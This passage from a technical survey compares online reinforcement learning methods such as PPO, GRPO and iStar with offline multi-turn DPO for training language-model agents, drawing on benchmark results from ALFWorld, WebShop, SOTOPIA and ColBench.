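Later research has largely treated equilibria and long conversations separately. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game from two players to many and tests the method on instruction-following, preference alignment and reasoning. For agents, *ArenaRL* (2026) has a judge compare pairs of complete task attempts, including their reasoning and tool calls. The judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. A tournament then turns the results into a ranking.

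*ArenaFlow* (2026) builds on this by ranking attempts in a single-elimination tournament, which takes seven matches to find a winner among eight attempts, compared with 28 if every pair meets. Among $N$ attempts, the one in place $k$, counting from 0, gets a reward of $1 - k/(N-1)$, and credit is then passed down to the steps within each attempt. But a tournament always produces a ranking, even when preferences form a cycle. If A goes straight to the final while B and C play each other, A wins the tournament 58% of the time and the others 21% each, so which lesson ranks first depends on the draw.

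*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compares attempts at several points in time. At each point, the judge considers only what happened from then on, and a turn gets credit for how often its continuation wins. Yu assumes a hidden score exists, so the method isn't designed for cyclic preferences. The experiments cover control tasks, not dialogue. In tests with language models as judges, comparisons were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than separate scores, which is a practical reason to use comparisons even when a score could exist.

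### How these methods differ from multi-turn DPO

| | Trajectory-level DPO | MTPO | MPO and OMPO, as tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | must follow a score | may form cycles | may form cycles, judged at every turn |
| Random user replies | leave transition noise | averaged in the Q-value | only the current replies count |
| Fresh data | optional | two new conversations per prompt throughout training | five samples per history in each of three rounds |
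| Critic | none | yes | none |
| Judge during training | none if the pairs are fixed | preference model | preference model |

MTPO can favor a reply with a lower average reward, even though it allows random replies. In the earlier choice between a safe reply and a risky one, the risky reply has the higher average reward but wins only 45% of comparisons. At MTPO's equilibrium, the model chooses the risky reply 49% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and less than 1% of the time with $\beta = 0.01$. Favoring the safe reply is correct if the goal is to win comparisons, but it is the same error as with DPO if the judge's choices stand for something measurable, such as money or recovered patients. Yu proves that comparing attempts step by step can lead to the same error.

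Online methods also need a way to judge new conversations reliably. Shani and colleagues trained their preference model once, on conversations collected in advance, so its judgments may become less reliable as the teacher's style changes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most theory in this area assumes the preferences are already known, while in practice each comparison takes resources to collect and the learner has to choose which ones to request.

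Even without human judges, MTPO requires a lot of computation. It uses a policy, a reference policy, a critic, a preference model and a simulated student, while DPO on recorded pairs needs only the first two. With models of at most 3 billion parameters, the reported speed is about 0.1 steps per second on a four-by-four array of TPU chips, so 50,000 steps take nearly six days. REFUEL avoids the critic, but it needs a numerical reward.

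## Does online reinforcement learning do better than offline multi-turn preference training?

In recent experiments, agents trained with online reinforcement learning usually score higher than agents trained on fixed preference pairs, but few experiments compare the two under equal conditions. A fair test would start both methods from the same model, train them on the same measure of success, and give them the same number of generated turns, computation, and tuning effort.

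The number of turns is especially hard to equalize. A dataset of 1,000 pairs with ten turns per attempt contains 20,000 generated turns. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained shopping agents for 200 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. At ten turns per attempt, that would be 256,000 turns, almost 13 times as many. Preference training doesn't always take less compute, though. M-DPO, for example, discarded most of the roughly 600,000 attempts it generated in each round.

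*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) compares two online methods under well-controlled conditions. Both methods use the same fine-tuned starting model, simulated user, training data, optimizer and number of steps, and each has three training runs. The comparisons between online training and multi-turn DPO are less strictly controlled.

### How PPO and GRPO update a model

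PPO generates attempts with the current policy and estimates whether each turn did better or worse than expected. A value network supplies the expectation, and the difference is the turn's advantage, $A_h$. In the multi-turn form given in *TSR* (2026), training maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_h A_h,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_h,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_h\big), \qquad \rho_h = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_h \mid s_h)}$$

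where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the attempts. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a turn did better than expected, training raises its probability, but the incentive disappears once the turn is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it. The same limit applies in the other direction to a turn that did worse. This clipping keeps one batch of attempts from changing the model too much.

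GRPO replaces the value network with a group of attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r(\tau_i) - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

The multi-turn version of GRPO described in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns the advantage of the whole attempt to every turn. It is therefore open to the same criticism as the trajectory-level DPO loss, that every turn gets the same credit or blame.

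GRPO's first update pushes the model in the same direction as trajectory-level DPO when it compares one successful and one failed attempt of equal length, which have advantages of 1 and −1. After that, DPO keeps raising the probability of the same successful attempt relative to the failed one, with a shrinking gradient, while GRPO samples new attempts.

Random replies affect the online methods differently. In the earlier choice between a safe reply and a risky one, the risky reply earns 2 on average and the safe reply earns 1. Subtracting the group mean preserves this difference, so on average training favours the risky reply. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can reverse this. With groups of eight and both replies equally likely, the average GRPO update makes the risky reply less likely. In 34% of groups no risky reply earns the payoff of 8, and the rewards are so close together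 that the division magnifies the small losses. When a risky reply does earn 8, the rewards are more spread out, so the division shrinks the effect of the gain. The reversal can't happen when attempts either succeed or fail, nor with RLOO, which compares each reward with the mean of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### Why early results favoured offline training

Song and colleagues also trained their fine-tuned Llama-2 agent with PPO. Shi and colleagues copied those PPO scores into the DMPO paper, but trained their own agents for the fine-tuning and ETO rows. The table gives average rewards from both papers.

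| Training | Source of the score | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on experts | ETO paper | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.530 |
| Fine-tuned on experts | DMPO paper | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| PPO | ETO paper, copied in the DMPO paper | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| ETO | ETO paper | 0.674 | 0.738 | 0.650 |
| ETO | DMPO paper | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |

ETO beat PPO on every test in both papers. PPO made the agent worse at ScienceWorld. The DMPO paper's two scores on the seen tasks there, 0.568 and 0.594, come from different agents, so the apparent small gain from PPO isn't real. On ALFWorld, PPO lowered the success rate from 60.0% to 22.1% on seen tasks and from 67.2% to 29.1% on unseen ones.

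The PPO training probably went wrong, because a method that merely learned little would have left those scores roughly unchanged. Song and colleagues blame the instability of reinforcement learning, especially on ALFWorld, where the only reward is success or failure. After the imitation stage that both methods shared, ETO also kept reusing the expert attempts, while PPO learned only from the rewards.

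PPO can work on these tasks. In *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), which matched computation across methods, PPO raised the ALFWorld success rate of a Qwen2.5-7B model from 44.6% to 54.7% and GRPO raised it to 60.5%, both averaged over three runs. The paper's main comparison has no DPO-trained agent, so it doesn't show that PPO would have beaten ETO.

### What newer experiments compare

Two further experiments, one by Liu and colleagues and one in *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), compare multi-turn DPO with alternatives on a single base model. *SWEET-RL* is often read as evidence for reinforcement learning, although all its training is offline. The table shows both experiments alongside the results on ALFWorld and WebShop.

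| Task and measure | Base model | Preference training | Online training | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unseen, % solved | Llama-2-7B-Chat | ETO 72.4 | PPO 29.1 | PPO damaged the agent; ETO kept using expert attempts |
| ALFWorld, % solved | Qwen2.5-7B | none | PPO 54.7, GRPO 60.5 | no preference-trained agent |
| WebShop, % solved | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | PPO 78.2, GRPO 80.1 | no preference-trained agent |
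| SOTOPIA, hard scenarios, goal score out of 10 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | offline DPO 6.40, online DPO 6.68 | GRPO 7.92 | different preparation; far more dialogues for GRPO than for offline DPO |
| ColBench programming, % solved | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | multi-turn DPO 34.4, SWEET-RL 40.4 | none | SWEET-RL's critic sees the solution |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the rows differ in base model, test or training setup. Even scores for similar models can't safely be compared across papers. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 62.1% of WebShop tasks in *Branching Policy Optimization*, while the Instruct version solved 80.1% in Liu and colleagues' experiment. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst online methods in either paper.

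The SOTOPIA row, which uses self-chat, is the closest to a direct test. GRPO beat online DPO by 1.24 points in the hard scenarios and by 0.66 over all scenarios (9.12 against 8.46). The three GRPO runs differed from each other by much less than this, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model before DPO but not before GRPO. The amounts of data also differed. GRPO trained for 800 steps of 128 dialogues each, or 102,400 dialogues. Offline DPO used the data from the SDPO project, where the segment-level method trained on about a thousand pairs. It is unclear from the paper whether online DPO generated as many dialogues as GRPO.

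GRPO's lead may also depend on self-chat, where a more accommodating model benefits twice because it plays both sides. With GPT-4o as the partner, GRPO scored 8.14 over all scenarios, nearly the same as the 8.13 SDPO reached in its own paper with Llama-3.1-8B. These scores come from different papers, but the scales seem to match, since whole-dialogue offline DPO scored 8.29 in self-chat in both. A direct comparison of GRPO and SDPO with an independent partner might therefore find a much smaller gap than the one in the SOTOPIA row.

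Other results on single base models are mixed. GRPO beat iterative DPO on mathematics without an interpreter, but RLOO did worse than comparable versions of DPO in the REFUEL experiments. The MTPO experiments did not include DPO.

### Does the loss matter more, or the freshness of the data?

GRPO differs from offline DPO in both its loss and its training data. Lanchantin and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences, but only on single-turn tasks. Their comparison of offline, semi-online and online DPO, described earlier, also included online GRPO. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved, averaged over 50 answers per problem.

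| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Training DPO on freshly generated answers instead of old ones raised its Math500 score by 5.0 points. Replacing the DPO loss with GRPO then changed the score by only 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. On open-ended instructions, online DPO did slightly better than GRPO overall, and both did much better than offline DPO.

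Lanchantin and colleagues also tried to give DPO more of the information GRPO uses. They paired every correct answer to a problem with every incorrect one, and in another run added the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. Neither change made a substantial difference. In this setting, the freshness of the data mattered more than the loss.

The SOTOPIA results show the opposite pattern. Moving from offline to online DPO raised the hard-scenario score by 0.28, and moving from online DPO to GRPO raised it by another 1.24. One possible reason is that DPO has a built-in penalty for departing from the reference policy, while Liu and colleagues removed this penalty from their GRPO training. When they added it to another online method on WebShop, the success rate dropped from 89.1% to 82.8%, though they ran each setting only once. GRPO can also use the size of score differences, which preference pairs discard.

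*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) also concludes that offline training isn't the only reason DPO performs worse than PPO. A useful experiment would train agents with each loss on the same stream of fresh attempts, with the same penalty.

Semi-online training may be especially useful for agents, because some attempts at a task take much longer than others. If most attempts finish in ten turns and one takes fifty, fully online training has to wait for the slowest attempt before the next update, while semi-online training can continue with attempts generated by slightly older weights. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this use but didn't test it.

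Online training with the DPO loss can be unstable. In the mathematics experiments, answers became drastically shorter and less accurate when the reference policy stayed fixed, so Lanchantin and colleagues updated it along with the answer-generating model. Answers also became less varied in every semi-online and online run, with both DPO and GRPO. Some DPO runs diverged suddenly, though changing the optimizer's settings made this less common.

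### Judging turns without new conversations

Zhou and colleagues built ColBench, a benchmark of tasks in which an agent and a user create something together. In its programming tasks, the agent gets a vague description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask for details and write the code. Llama-3.1-70B simulates the user and has access to the correct function. The agent succeeds only if its code passes all ten hidden tests.

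SWEET-RL trains on 15,000 recorded conversations in two stages. The first stage trains a critic, a language model that sees the correct code as well as the conversation. If the correct function rounds prices down, for example, the critic can recognize a question about rounding as useful before the user answers it. The critic rates a turn by

$$A_\theta(s_h,a_h,c) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{h,l} \mid s_h, a_{h,<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{h,l} \mid s_h, a_{h,<l}, c)}$$

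where $c$ is the correct code and $L$ is the number of tokens in the turn. The critic learns from pairs of whole conversations with the same kind of loss as M-DPO, applied to the sums of these ratings.

In the second stage, the agent writes 16 candidates for each turn of a recorded conversation. The critic ranks them, and the agent trains with ordinary DPO on pairs of one candidate from the top half and one from the bottom half. The agent never sees the correct code, and nobody has to continue the conversations.

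| Training on the programming tasks | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4 |
| Rejection sampling | 28.2 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the correct code | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL, critic with a separate output layer for scores | 36.2 |
| SWEET-RL, without division by $L$ | 3.6 |

With 1,000 test tasks, the six-point lead over multi-turn DPO is nearly three standard errors. But without access to the correct code, SWEET-RL did worse than multi-turn DPO. The critic also needs enough data, and with 3,000 recorded conversations multi-turn DPO was still ahead. Zhou and colleagues left out PPO and similar methods to avoid collecting new conversations with people. Their results therefore support using better judgments of single turns, but they don't show whether online training would have done even better.

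The experiment also shows an advantage of offline preference training, which can improve a strong model with old conversations from a weaker one. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the 8-billion-parameter model's conversations, rejection sampling lowered its success rate from 35.0% to 31.9%, probably because it taught the larger model to copy a weaker one. Multi-turn DPO raised the rate to 41.8% with data from the same source, and SWEET-RL raised it to 45.6%.

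### Using a DPO loss inside online training

Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches in iStar, short for "implicit step rewards for agentic RL". They aim to improve on methods such as RAGEN that train on one final reward per attempt, which gives little information about individual turns. Each training step has four parts:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and an automatic check or a judge scores the results.
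2. A second language model, the step-reward model $\pi_\phi$, trains on pairs of better and worse attempts with the trajectory-level DPO loss. Its reference policy is the agent's latest version, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
3. Each turn receives the reward $\beta \log \big(\pi_\phi(a_h \mid s_h)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_h \mid s_h)\big)$.
4. The agent trains with GRPO, RLOO or a similar method on a combined advantage, $A = A^{\text{attempt}} + \alpha A^{\text{turn}}$.

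Both advantages are standardized, so they average zero and have comparable sizes. Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of 1 and one of its turns has a turn-level advantage of −1.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the total for that turn is −0.5, so training makes the turn less likely, whereas GRPO alone would make it more likely because the attempt succeeded.

With RLOO as the base method, iStar raised success from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. On SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, it raised GRPO's score from 7.92 to 8.06 in self-chat and from 6.68 to 7.16 with GPT-4o. The paper reports the SOTOPIA gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or relative gains of about 2% and 7%.

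The weight $\alpha$ needs careful tuning. In single runs on WebShop, the success rate was 89.1% with $\alpha = 1$, but only 79.7% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 78.1% with $\alpha = 2$, close to the 76.6% without step rewards. For every method, the reported scores are the best reached on the validation tasks during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

Liu and colleagues show that the step-reward model's loss is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry comparison of summed step rewards. This doesn't guarantee that each reward measures its own turn's contribution. When the other speaker's replies are random, the step rewards are affected by the same transition noise as any trajectory-level DPO loss. But the agent also trains on the actual result of each attempt, so errors in the step rewards don't completely determine what it learns.

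GiGPO (Feng et al., 2025) evaluates individual turns without a second model. It finds situations that recur across attempts at the same task and compares the agent's actions in them. For example, if four attempts reach the same product page, GiGPO can compare buying the product with going back. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it solved 84.1% of WebShop tasks, against 80.1% for GRPO, but made almost no difference on VisualSokoban. GiGPO has almost nothing to compare in open conversation, because two attempts almost never reach identical situations.

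*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes another hybrid that gathers data in batches. The current model holds complete conversations, and a reward model learns to predict the final result from the history and the next reply. Ordinary single-turn PPO then trains the model to write replies with better predicted results, and the cycle repeats. The paper proves that improving the replies in every state improves the policy over whole conversations, much as with MTPO's updates. Predicting the average result also averages out chance variation in user replies, given enough conversations.

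### What developers of agents use now

According to *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), methods from the PPO family dominate the post-training of agents. GRPO is the most common, mainly because it needs no value network, and many newer methods build on it. The paper lists the open-weight GLM-4.5 among the large agentic models trained with these methods. A common recipe is to fine-tune on successful attempts, then train online in the environment.

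Developers still have to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. LOOP, which uses a leave-one-out version of PPO to train agents to operate everyday applications, drops the hardest tasks because they harmed training. If every attempt at a task fails, the task provides no training signal for either GRPO or DPO.

The choice of online algorithm can matter as well. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE++ on tasks that included a crafting game and web research. GRPO compares each reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, while REINFORCE++ uses the average of the whole batch. The group average accounts for how hard each task is, which is a more plausible explanation for GRPO's advantage than the one in the paper. The paper credits a "learned baseline", but GRPO doesn't learn one. On SOTOPIA's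 self-chat tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, however, the two methods scored almost the same.

Online training can still fail for technical reasons. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) studies mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of their network for each token. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model can select different parts for the same text. On software-repair tasks, GRPO training collapsed after about 90 steps, and the model solved 31.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Making the selections match prevented the collapse and raised the score to 38.6%. Offline DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't generate attempts during training.

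Preference pairs are still common in training general chat models, including Olmo 3 and EngGPT2, but those pairs compare single replies rather than whole attempts at a task.
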